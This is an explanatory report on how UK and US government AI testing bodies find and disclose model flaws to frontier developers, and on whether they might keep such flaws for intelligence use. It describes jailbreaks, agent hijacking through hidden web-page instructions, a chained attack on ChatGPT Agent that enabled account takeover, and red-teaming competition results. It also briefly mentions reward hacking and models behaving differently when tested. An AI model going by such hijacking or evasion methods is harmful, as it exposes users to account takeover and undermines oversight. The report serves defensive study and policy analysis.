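# How government AI testing bodies share model flaws with frontier developers, and whether war would lead them to keep flaws secret

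## Who tests frontier models for governments, and what can happen to a flaw

Governments test frontier AI models, the most capable ones, to learn what dangerous tasks the models can help with and how well their safeguards hold. The best-known government testers are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They test models from frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, often before public release. When they find a weakness, they normally tell the developer, who tries to fix it.

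Government testing bodies and developers share information about model flaws under voluntary agreements. The same governments also run armed forces and intelligence agencies that could exploit some of those flaws, and it is not obvious whether a government would disclose them to developers or keep them secret in a war or under a national-security order. Much depends on who the testers are, whom they answer to, and what options they have once they find a flaw.

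### The two testing bodies

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced the UK institute in November 2023 at a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), a civilian ministry, but works with the national security agencies. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) put its staff at roughly 100. In its annual report, DSIT (2026) counted more than 100 technical staff alone, so the total is probably higher. It also said the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models. The AI Security Institute reports its own funding as £66 million a year, with priority access to publicly owned computing worth over £1.5 billion.

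The American body, CAISI, is smaller, and its staff is harder to count. The Commerce Department set it up as the US AI Safety Institute after President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce agency that works mainly on measurement and technical standards. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* shows 93 positions for all of the agency's AI work, which is a rough upper limit on CAISI's staff. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that the British institute has more than three times CAISI's staff, which would leave CAISI with a few dozen people.

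The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated that CAISI had about $15 million for the 2026 financial year, made up of $10 million from Congress and a share of a two-year loan from a government technology fund. In its budget slides, NIST (2026) listed the centre's regular funding as $11 million and requested $28 million for 2027. The UK institute's £66 million is about $88 million at the exchange rate The New York Times used. That is nearly six times CAISI's total with the loan and about eight times its regular funding, which is why published comparisons of the two budgets disagree. IFP estimated that a minimal CAISI would need $26 million a year, and that one able to carry out all its tasks under the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan would need $84 million.

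Both bodies dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* treated the change as a symbol of shifting political priorities. The British body changed its name from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute in February. Its published research areas still include alignment (whether AI systems behave as intended) and control (how to oversee systems that do not), so the new name did not narrow its work to hacking and weapons.

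The American change went further. In August 2024, NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* described the institute's purpose as advancing the science of AI safety and addressing the risks of advanced systems. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into CAISI. According to NIST slides (2025), the centre stayed inside NIST and became industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI. SSTI, which follows science policy, said CAISI's new tasks included writing security guidelines, helping industry with voluntary standards and making voluntary agreements with developers. IFP described the new mandate as a turn toward national-security risks and foreign developers.

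CAISI has since been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. According to *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026), the federal government began using "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in autumn 2026, though some experts call the new term more aspirational than accurate. Most of the centre's public work predates the change, so CAISI is the more useful name to know.

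The mission statement on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the centre the lead on unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The centre is a civilian body, but its mission also includes looking for security weaknesses and hidden backdoors in adversaries' AI, and coordinating with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

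The centre's formal line of command is documented, but it is less clear who directs it in practice. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, updated at the end of September 2026, says that the centre reports directly to the NIST director. Two weeks later, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, cited two unnamed former officials who said that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story also said that the centre had no permanent head. One director had lost the job within days in April, and the next had resigned after a few months.

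Neither body is a regulator. The New York Times noted that the British institute has no regulatory power, and Transformer wrote that nobody in the federal government or at the frontier developers has a legal duty to listen to CAISI. In June 2026, an export-control order from another part of the Commerce Department led Anthropic to take a model offline. CAISI had tested the model, but its tests seem to have had little influence on the order. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee advanced a bill the same month to write CAISI into law. According to Transformer, the bill would give the centre stability and somewhat more money but leave its job largely unchanged.

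Both bodies therefore depend on developers for access. The extent of that access varies, and accounts of it conflict. CyberScoop reported in 2025 that OpenAI and Anthropic had given government researchers access to models, safety filters and training data, but The New York Times reported in 2026 that the UK institute's researchers do not learn how the top models are trained. A company that stopped trusting the testers could stop sending them models, which gives the testers a practical reason to be open about what they find.

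### Flaws, safeguards and jailbreaks

Suppose a school offers its pupils a homework chatbot, and the developer wants it to explain things but never write a whole essay.

A *flaw* is any weakness in a model, or in the product around it, that lets someone misuse or hijack it or makes it act against its developer's intent. For example, a product that let one pupil open another pupil's saved conversations would have a flaw, even if the model behaved perfectly.

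A *safeguard* is a measure that stops a model from giving help it should not give. The developer might train the chatbot to refuse requests for essays, then add a separate filter that blocks any essay it still writes. Frontier developers layer safeguards in a similar way to prevent help with things like weapons and hacking.

A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington security policy think tank CNAS, describes it as extra content wrapped around a forbidden request to trick the system into answering. For example, if a chatbot is supposed to refuse to write pupils' essays, a pupil who gets one by asking it to play a novelist with a deadline has jailbroken it.

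If the same wrapping also produced finished lab reports, translations and maths homework, the pupil would have a *universal jailbreak*, one that works across many different forbidden requests, whereas a non-universal jailbreak works for only one or a few. "Universal" describes only breadth, which people arguing about a particular jailbreak often forget. A narrow jailbreak that yields one dangerous answer can matter more than a broad one that yields only information found in a library. CNAS proposes that officials also weigh how dangerous the released material is, how many people could repeat the jailbreak, and whether it works only for a single reply or keeps working through long stretches of independent work by the model.

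*Red-teaming* means attacking a system with permission to find its flaws. The school could ask two teachers to spend an afternoon trying to get an essay out of the chatbot and write down whatever worked. UK AISI employs a team for this, and CAISI lists both manual and automated red-teaming among its activities.

### Three kinds of flaw

The flaws that government testers report differ in who gets hurt and in how a developer can repair them. Three kinds recur.

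Some flaws are security holes in the ordinary software around the model, such as the login system, the browser it controls or the accounts it can reach. In 2025, CAISI's testers found two such holes in an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks for a user, such as operating websites. A stranger could use holes like these to attack the user. Software companies have dealt with such holes for decades and can often close one by changing some code.

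Other flaws, such as jailbreaks, let users get past safeguards against misuse. Here the attacker is the user, and the possible victims are third parties who may never have used the product. Jailbreaks are harder to fix permanently. A model learns when to refuse from examples, as CNAS explains, so it will always misjudge some requests. A developer can make the model more cautious, but then it also refuses more harmless requests. Anthropic knowingly accepted more of these refusals with Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. After government testers found one universal jailbreak, CyberScoop reported, Anthropic restructured its whole safeguard system instead of trying to patch the flaw.

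The remaining kind is evidence that a model acts against its developer's intent without any attacker involved. One well-known form is reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating on a task. The homework chatbot, for example, might mark every pupil's answer correct because pupils then rate it highly. CAISI lists reward hacking among the risks its agent-security team assesses. UK AISI studies whether models recognise that they are being tested and behave differently as a result, which would undermine the tests. Such evidence tends to be a pattern across many trials that can be interpreted in more than one way. No single line of code is at fault, so the developer may have to change how it trains the model.

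These kinds of flaw can combine. In agent hijacking, for example, an outsider hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page. The hidden text exploits the model's readiness to follow instructions, and a security hole in the surrounding product can make the consequences much worse.

### What a government can do with a flaw

Testing bodies usually disclose a flaw, which here means telling the developer privately so that it can be fixed. Xander Davies, who leads UK AISI's red team, told The New York Times that companies try to fix what the team finds and then "report something back to us". The public may not hear of the flaw until months later, if at all.

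Whoever finds a flaw can also tell other agencies or allied governments. The US centre runs a taskforce on testing AI for national security, and NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists its members as experts from Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, the National Institutes of Health and the National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA gathers foreign intelligence and defends government systems. The taskforce therefore provides a channel to the NSA in peacetime, with no special order needed. Its stated purpose is research and testing, however, and its existence does not show that details of particular flaws reach the NSA this way. Britain's AI Security Institute counts sharing findings with allies as part of its work.

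Testers can also publish a flaw. This warns everyone at once, including attackers, so testers often publish a general finding and withhold the details. Publishing is especially useful for models that anyone can download, because users can keep running old copies long after a fix comes out. Senator Budd's office (2026) praised CAISI's published work on security weaknesses in the Chinese DeepSeek models, saying it helped businesses avoid them. The senator wrote in response to press reports that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its test results. The halt does not appear to be total, because NIST's website lists a later CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in mid-June 2026, and the centre still publishes technical guidance. The UK institute also publishes a good deal, but shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies.

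A government can classify a finding, which makes it a crime to pass it to people without clearance. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that the US body CAISI would test the three companies' models in classified environments. Officials can still brief a developer's cleared staff about a classified flaw, but whoever controls the secret decides whether to tell anyone.

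Finally, a government can retain the flaw, withholding it from the developer either to use it or simply to keep it secret. Britain and the United States each have a procedure, called an equities process, for deciding whether to disclose or retain ordinary software flaws. A state might retain a model flaw to spy on or disrupt an adversary that relies on the model, which would work only until the developer fixed the flaw. Meanwhile, everyone else who relies on the model stays exposed, because a criminal or a rival state can find the same flaw and the developer doesn't know to fix it.

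## The 2024 testing agreements

On August 29, 2024, the US institute announced its first agreements with frontier developers, one with OpenAI and one with Anthropic. Each is a memorandum of understanding, a written statement of what the two parties intend to do. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described them as not legally binding, so neither side could sue the other for ignoring its memorandum.

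By then the US institute already had a memorandum with its British counterpart, which had been testing models for months. These documents are the obvious place to look for a rule about what a government must do when it finds a flaw. But neither company's memorandum appears to be public in full, so outsiders have to rely on announcements and summaries.

### OpenAI and Anthropic sign with the US institute

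According to NIST, the institute gets access to each company's "major new models" before and after their public release. The announcement doesn't define "major", so the companies presumably have some say in which models qualify. Testing before release lets a developer fix a flaw before outsiders can exploit it. Later tests can catch flaws that the first round missed or that changes to the product introduced. The institute and the companies also planned joint research on measuring capabilities and risks, and on reducing the risks.

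NIST wrote that the institute "plans to provide feedback" on potential safety improvements, in close collaboration with the UK institute. This is the closest the announcement comes to a promise to disclose flaws. It does not oblige the institute to disclose them, and the feedback could be anything from a precise account of a working jailbreak to a page of general advice about refusal training. In 2025 the institute, by then renamed, went beyond general advice and told OpenAI about the two security holes in the company's agent.

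Both companies welcomed the arrangement. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that it was important for this to happen at the national level. Jackson read this as a criticism of SB 1047, a California bill that would have penalized companies for breaking its safety rules. A company that breaks a voluntary memorandum risks bad press and a worse relationship with the government, but not a fine.

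Sixteen AI companies had already accepted the Biden administration's voluntary safety commitments, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. The memoranda went further, because government staff would examine the models.

### Britain's access, and the link between the institutes

Britain started earlier. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other large AI firms agreed to a voluntary scheme that would let safety institutes test new models before release, The Press and Journal reported.

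The British AI Security Institute tested publicly available frontier models in April 2024, according to its *Fourth progress report*. The tests covered hacking, chemistry and biology, autonomous systems and the strength of safeguards. The institute then tested the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic launched it in June 2024. FedScoop reported that the British institute passed the results to its US counterpart, which had not yet announced its own agreement with Anthropic.

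That handover took place under a memorandum the two governments had signed on April 1, 2024. The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) says the institutes intend to build a common approach to evaluating models, run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model, do technical research together and look into exchanging staff. They also intend to share information "across the breadth of their activities". The British side told TIME that the Americans could rely on it somewhat while setting up their own institute.

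The sharing must comply with national laws, regulations and contracts. A developer could in principle agree with one institute that certain results go no further, which would keep them from the other institute. Whether any developer has done this is not public. National law is probably the more important limit in a crisis, because once a government classifies a finding, its secrecy rules apply even to sharing with an ally. These limits concern what London and Washington may tell each other. The published note contains no commitment about what either must tell a developer.

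The British government presents the note as a summary of the memorandum's key elements, so the signed document may contain more. The two governments did publish the memorandum for a later agreement that also covers AI, the US-UK "technology prosperity deal" discussed by the law firm Pinsent Masons.

The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes testing before and after deployment, and coordination on national security with government experts, including the National Cyber Security Centre. The centre is part of GCHQ, the signals-intelligence agency. A jailbreak that got a model to help with hacking would interest both GCHQ and the model's developer.

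### The first joint tests

The April memorandum included plans for a joint test of a publicly available model. By the autumn the institutes were testing unreleased models together, starting with an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in October 2024. They measured the model's abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development, attacked its safeguards, and published a joint report in November.

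When the US testers tried jailbreaks that were already public, the model in most cases gave answers its safeguards should have blocked. The British testers added jailbreaks of their own and also routinely got past the safeguards. Both institutes noted that earlier research had found the same weakness in other AI systems. They tested particular versions of the safeguards, so the results do not cover every protection that Anthropic might have put around the finished product.

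The institutes gave Anthropic their findings before it released the model. How far the findings changed the model or its safeguards is not public. This is an early documented case of governments disclosing jailbreaks to a developer. Disclosure did not guarantee that the jailbreaks would be dealt with before release, because no published term required Anthropic to do so.

The institutes next tested OpenAI's o1, an early "reasoning" model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. They again gave the developer their findings before release, and they published a report in December 2024. The report covered o1's abilities in hacking, biology, and software and AI development, but not its safeguards, so it doesn't show how easily someone could misuse the model. On the US institute's hacking challenges, o1 did better than the models it was compared with, partly because it solved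 cryptography puzzles that none of the others could.

### A channel for dangerous findings

While this testing was under way, President Biden issued a national security memorandum on AI. Despite the similar name, it was an instruction to federal agencies, and no company was a party to it. *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, dates it to October 24, 2024 and describes it as nearly 40 pages long.

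The memorandum made the US institute "the primary United States Government point of contact with private sector AI developers" (quoted in the law firm Fenwick's *White House Issues Memorandum on Fostering the Safety, Security, and Trustworthiness*). It also gave the institute 180 days to issue guidance for developers on testing models and managing their risks. According to Covington's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the memorandum directed the Commerce Department to set up voluntary, unclassified pre-deployment testing through the institute.

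If the institute or another agency determined that someone could use a model's capabilities to do significant harm to public safety, the institute was also to be the main channel for telling the developer and passing on any advice on reducing the risk. A weapons laboratory that found such a danger would therefore normally go through the institute rather than contact the company directly.

That provision settled who would tell developers about findings, but it set no deadline and did not plainly order agencies to report everything they found. It also covered dangerous capabilities, which are not the same as flaws. A jailbreak that got a model to help with a biological weapon would plausibly count, but a security hole in a login system probably would not. An agency that kept a finding secret could argue that it had not broken the rule, because it had not bypassed the institute.

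Elsewhere, according to Mondaq's *The Biden Administration Issues National Security Memorandum on AI*, the memorandum did instruct agencies to give developers timely cybersecurity and counterintelligence information to help them protect their innovations. That covers warnings about spies and hackers who target AI companies, but it would not obviously cover a jailbreak that the government's own testers had found.

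In November 2024 the institute set up TRAINS, a taskforce on testing AI for national security that it chairs, to put the memorandum's government-wide approach into practice. Besides the NSA, the founding members included ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend civilian networks. NIST wrote that members would carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises, on subjects ranging from nuclear security to conventional military capabilities. By May 2026, the taskforce had participants from more than 10 agencies.

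Joint red-teaming makes it harder to keep a flaw within a civilian agency. If an NSA specialist takes part in an exercise that uncovers a jailbreak, the NSA learns of it when the civilian testers do, and nobody has to decide whether to pass it on. No public record shows this happening with a particular flaw.

CAISI kept the role of main contact under the Trump administration, although an order of June 2026 put classified testing under the NSA.

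### Who has signed since

In February 2025, the institute signed a research and development agreement with Scale AI, a company that specialises in testing and evaluation. Such agreements are a standard way for the government and a private firm to do joint research. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) described the agreement's first product, a set of 600 chemistry questions called DualChem. The government chose the subject. The questions are realistic, and their answers could serve harmless or harmful ends. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models on them.

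The models typically got about half the questions right, and the best got roughly two-thirds. More worrying for safeguards, the models usually answered even when they had recognised that a question might have a harmful use. Scale published this as a general pattern, which doesn't give anyone a usable jailbreak.

Scale also kept the questions private, because models learn from widely distributed tests and then score well on them without having improved. Government testers have the same reason to withhold some details from a developer. A company could train a model on the exact questions the model had failed, which would raise its score without making it safer. So a tester who withholds part of a result is not necessarily keeping a flaw secret so that a government can use it.

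On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of frontier developers with agreements to five. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reported that CAISI had also renegotiated its older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. CAISI did not say in the announcement which clauses had changed.

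The stated aims had changed, though. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the newer agreements support information-sharing, voluntary product improvements, and a clear understanding within government of AI capabilities and international competition. A test could add to the government's understanding even if the developer learned nothing from it.

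By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers frequently gave it models with reduced or removed safeguards. A version with its refusals removed, called a helpful-only model, lets testers measure what a model could do if someone got past those refusals. Testers who have one do not need a jailbreak to get dangerous help, which removes one possible reason for keeping a jailbreak. However, a state that wanted to disrupt an adversary's AI system would still need a flaw in the version the adversary was using.

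How testers connect to a model also affects what a developer can find out for itself. Anthropic lists both government institutes among its outside testers on its Transparency Hub, a web page about its voluntary commitments. External evaluations run through the company's API, the interface through which other software sends requests to a model, with "zero data retention" settings when eligible. Those settings prevent storage of the content, which is sensible when testers are asking about weapons, but Anthropic may then have no record of a jailbreak that a tester found and did not report. How often government tests use the settings is not public.

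### What the published terms leave open

The US body's 2024 and 2026 announcements and the summary of the US-UK memorandum contain no duty to disclose every flaw and no deadline for disclosure. A tester who spent three months getting a report through a security review before sending it to the developer would not have broken any published rule.

The announcements also do not limit what other agencies may do with a finding. The 2026 announcement suggests wider access, since evaluators from across government may take part in tests and regularly provide feedback through TRAINS. The US-UK summary makes information-sharing subject to law and contracts, but that condition applies to exchanges between the two institutes and would not stop an American intelligence agency from using an American tester's findings.

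The agreements contain almost nothing about emergencies. NIST wrote that the 2026 agreements have the flexibility to respond rapidly to continued advances in AI, which could allow a hurried test of a surprisingly capable model. That flexibility does not settle whether flaws would still be disclosed to developers if the country went to war, or who could suspend disclosure.

A press release leaves out most of what is in an agreement, so these gaps are weak evidence about the signed texts. The memoranda may well contain confidentiality clauses, because a developer would be unlikely to hand over an unreleased model without protection for its trade secrets. Such a clause would normally stop the government from leaking information, but it would not oblige the government to tell the developer about a flaw.

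Newer arrangements have not filled the gaps. In September 2026 President Trump announced the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a separate pact in which large technology companies agreed to keep internal controls on their AI and to work with external auditors. Trump called it "morally binding". Companies appear to be able to choose their own evaluators and do not appear to have to publish the findings, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). The White House also finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026, but had not released it to the public as of September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

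## CAISI's test of ChatGPT Agent in 2025

In the summer of 2025, CAISI reported two serious flaws in OpenAI's new ChatGPT Agent, though no published rule required it to, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The case matters because an intelligence agency could have used these flaws to spy on people. Almost every detail about the case comes from OpenAI.

### The product, and what CAISI already knew about hijacking

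On July 17, 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on the web for a user. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the agent works through a remote browser, can run code and can connect to outside accounts such as Google Drive. A user might log the agent in to an email account and a travel site, then ask it to rebook a flight. During that session, the agent can do much of what the user could do on both sites.

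This makes hijacking a serious worry, since a hijacked agent could send private data to a stranger. OpenAI trained the model to ignore instructions hidden in web pages and added filters. It also made the agent ask before taking certain actions, and pause in sensitive places such as a bank account if the user stopped watching. In OpenAI's own tests, the trained model, without the other defences, ignored 95% of the stray instructions in its visual browser. It resisted 67% of attacks that told it to fetch private data, compared with 75% for an older OpenAI agent.

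CAISI had been working on hijacking since at least January 2025. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes experiments on agents powered by the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which showed that an agent can usually resist known attacks and still be vulnerable to new ones designed for its model. The best attack in a public test suite hijacked the agent 11% of the time. CAISI's staff and red-teamers from the UK institute then designed attacks for that model, and the best of those worked 81% of the time.

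The testers also repeated their attacks, which raised the average success rate across five harmful tasks from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25 attempts at each task. The same model can respond differently to the same input, so an attacker who fails once can often try again.

### How CAISI found the flaws

OpenAI published the only detailed account of the test, *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*, on September 12, 2025. CAISI's team, which included specialists in cybersecurity and agent security, used early access to ChatGPT Agent to learn how the system was built, and later attacked the released product. OpenAI dates this work to July. If all of it took place that month, CAISI found the flaws within about two weeks of the launch.

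In the system card, OpenAI mentions CAISI's early access only in connection with safeguards against biological misuse, which the UK institute was also testing. It credits the outside hijacking tests to several unnamed cybersecurity organisations. The two accounts are compatible, since CAISI could have learned the system's design while testing the biological safeguards and later used that knowledge to test for hijacking. OpenAI and its outside testers missed the flaws, which were in a product that people were already using.

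Both flaws were ordinary security holes. CAISI at first judged that other protections in the product would stop attackers from exploiting them. CyberScoop attributed this judgement to OpenAI's engineers, but OpenAI attributed it to CAISI.

CAISI kept looking and found that it could get past those protections by combining the two flaws with a hijacking attack, which worked about half the time. OpenAI did not publish the number of attempts, so the figure is only a rough guide. The testers also used ChatGPT Agent to help find the flaws.

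In some circumstances, a sufficiently skilled attacker could have taken remote control of the computer systems that the agent could reach during a session. The attacker could also have impersonated the user on other websites where the user had logged in. A stranger could have read the email of the traveller rebooking a flight and acted as the traveller on the travel site.

OpenAI wrote that CAISI reported "these attacks" immediately. It is unclear whether CAISI mentioned the two flaws while it still thought they were harmless, or only once it had a working attack. The gap could have been hours or weeks. This matters for disclosure in general because a tester who believes a flaw is harmless has little reason to report it quickly, and an agency that wanted to keep a flaw secret could claim to believe the same.

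### A repair that reached every user at once

OpenAI has not said how or where it made the repair. It most likely did so on its own servers, since the agent works in a remote browser and OpenAI can update its filters centrally. A repair there would apply to every user's next session without anyone having to install anything.

When the maker of ordinary phone or laptop software issues an update, some owners install it months later or never. Attackers can compare the old and new versions to work out what the maker repaired, then target people who still have the old one. A repair on a company's servers leaves no old copies in use and gives attackers no new copy to examine. But it cannot recover stolen data, and users have to take the company's word that it worked.

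One business day is quick even for OpenAI. The security firm Aurascape reported a flaw in ChatGPT's agent on August 4, 2025, and said OpenAI confirmed it the same day and patched it within two weeks. In June 2026 another firm, Zenity, reported an agent flaw on a Thursday and OpenAI fixed it by the following Monday, according to SecurityWeek contributor Townsend. These few cases can't show that OpenAI treats government reports as more urgent, because the flaws probably differed in how dangerous and how hard to fix they were.

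The speed of the fix is believable partly because the attack depended on several steps, so OpenAI could have stopped it by closing the software holes without making the model better at resisting hijacking. Hijacking itself is much harder to eliminate. *Agent Security RFI*, a comment CNAS sent to CAISI, attributes this to the fact that an agent's behaviour arises from billions of numerical parameters, which developers cannot inspect like lines of code or test exhaustively. *Public Comment Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, cites a December 2025 news report that OpenAI thought hijacking might never be "solved" for agents that browse the web.

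### What the flaws were worth to a spy

An intelligence agency would probably value flaws like these more than any jailbreak. Its own experts or a helpful-only model may be able to provide the dangerous help that a jailbreak unlocks, whereas the ChatGPT Agent flaws offered access to a particular person's accounts. A spy could have read messages or sent them in the target's name without breaking into the target's own computer or stealing a password for each site. To the websites involved, this might have looked like activity by the logged-in user.

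Researchers at the security firm Radware found a similar flaw in Deep Research, another ChatGPT agent, that could have let attackers extract data from users' personal and corporate Gmail accounts. OpenAI patched that flaw too, as Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Fixed ChatGPT Security Flaw That Put Gmail Data at Risk* (2025) reported.

The attack would have been of limited use to a spy. It worked only on users of ChatGPT Agent, which was a few weeks old at most, and many of the people American spies care about would never have used it. It also reached only what the agent could reach in that session. The attack had a 50% success rate, and retrying would have been risky because each failure would have given the target or OpenAI another chance to notice.

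OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of disclosure, ending any intelligence value they had. The fix shut out foreign spies and criminals, but also American spies. An equities process is supposed to weigh this protection against the intelligence lost.

Other agencies may have learned of the flaws through the TRAINS taskforce, which includes the NSA, before they were fixed. In slides from March 2026, NIST (2026) listed distributing findings to national-security partners "for use in their mission space" as one of the taskforce's goals. That phrase could cover both spying and defending government computers. No public record shows that CAISI passed these flaws on, and the NSA would have had almost no time to use them because they were fixed so quickly. It could still have learned something from the general approach, which would remain useful after the fix.

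### What CAISI and NIST have confirmed

NIST confirmed the outline of OpenAI's account 13 days after OpenAI published it. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) says that CAISI worked with both companies to identify security issues, and refers readers to the companies' own posts for the "concrete security improvements" that followed. It does not give the number of flaws, the time OpenAI took to repair them or the success rate of the attack.

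NIST also wrote that the work was done in partnership with the UK institute, whereas OpenAI credits CAISI alone with finding the agent flaws. The accounts may not conflict, because NIST was summarising work with two companies in a few sentences.

OpenAI had an interest in looking quick and cooperative, but CAISI knew what had happened, and NIST is unlikely to have sent the public to an account it thought was badly wrong. It is therefore fairly safe to believe that CAISI found flaws and told OpenAI, which fixed them. However, OpenAI is the only source for the claim that the repair took one day, and neither side has published a retest showing that the attack stopped working.

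CAISI could have used the case as an example in January 2026, when it asked the public for advice on securing agents. But *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) cited none of CAISI's own hijacking research except the work from January 2025. It also set aside ordinary software flaws to focus on risks that come from the model, although the attack on ChatGPT Agent had needed both kinds of flaw. CAISI asked how developers should patch agents and whether some disclosures could create new weaknesses.

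*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reported wide agreement that agents bring new security threats and that established security practices need adapting. Some respondents wanted the government to help with sharing information.

Confidentiality may explain why CAISI has published so little about the case. According to the March 2026 slides, its memoranda with developers provide for sharing test results confidentially, partly to improve safeguards, so the public should not expect to hear about every weakness CAISI reports to them. The memoranda also waive the companies' terms of service so that CAISI can try jailbreaks and look for security holes. The slides only summarize the memoranda, so they don't establish whether CAISI must share everything it finds with developers.

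### Later work on hijacking

CAISI's later publications on hijacking describe many successful attacks but no case of a developer fixing a particular flaw. The largest body of evidence comes from a public competition run by Gray Swan, an AI security testing company, with support from the UK institute and several developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) analyses the results and has co-authors from both government institutes, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

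The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. An attack usually counted as a success only if it made the agent do something harmful and hide this from the user in its final reply. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These rates are far lower than the 50% in the ChatGPT Agent case, but the competition counted every attempt, including participants' early failures, while CAISI's figure was for one finished attack. Participants also had an advantage over most real attackers because they could see the agent's conversation with its user.

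Some of the attacks worked on several companies' models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* noted that attacks which beat the more resistant models were especially likely to work on weaker ones. Telling only one developer about a hijacking technique may therefore leave other developers' users exposed. The software holes CAISI found were in OpenAI's product, but the hijacking part of its attack might have worked on other companies' products. It is not publicly known whether CAISI warned any other company.

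Gray Swan has continued the competition. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), about a model from the AI company Reflection, lists further rounds up to August 2026 and names both government institutes as partners. In October 2026 the US centre also published voluntary guidance on the related problem of agent incidents, with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines these incidents as ones in which no attacker directed the agent, which excludes hijacking.

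The competition also gave the two governments a large collection of working attacks. Dziemian and colleagues wrote that Gray Swan gives each partner company the attacks on that company's models, along with attacks on models that anyone can download. The two institutes get all the attacks, including those on models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. Gray Swan published 95 of the attacks on Alibaba's model, but it is not clear that the Chinese companies received the rest. CAISI said it would use the data to advise on future competitions and improve its own tests.

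## Repeated government testing of OpenAI's and Anthropic's misuse safeguards

OpenAI fixed the security holes in ChatGPT Agent within a day, but jailbreaks took much longer to deal with. From May to August 2025, UK AISI repeatedly attacked the safeguards that stop OpenAI's models from helping with biological misuse, and both governments did the same to Anthropic's safeguards. The testers repeated their attacks because a fix usually stops the jailbreak that prompted it but not every variation.

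This work let the testers see the defences much more closely than an outside attacker can. A government that wanted to keep jailbreaks for its own use would also want that view.

### UK AISI and OpenAI's biological safeguards

OpenAI trains the model to refuse harmful requests. It also uses monitors, which are separate AI models that read the conversation and block harmful material. It can ban accounts that set off too many warnings.

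UK AISI began attacking these layers in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. Its team of red-teamers and biosecurity specialists looked for universal jailbreaks.

OpenAI gave the testers prototypes of unreleased safeguards, helpful-only models and its internal guidance on what counts as biological misuse. The testers could also read the monitors' chain of thought, which is the reasoning these models write out before deciding whether to block something. UK AISI could therefore see why a request failed, whereas an ordinary attacker learns only that it did. OpenAI switched off some safeguard layers so that the testers could attack the others separately, and it disabled account bans during the tests.

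The UK AISI and OpenAI teams met roughly once a week. UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI attacked the new version. OpenAI also built test versions to follow up on particular results. Repeated rounds can show a developer whether its repairs work, while a single test before a launch can only identify flaws.

Over the summer, UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. Depending on the flaw, OpenAI changed the engineering of the product, corrected the way its software enforced its policies, or gave its classifiers more training. (A classifier is an AI model that sorts material into categories such as harmful and harmless.)

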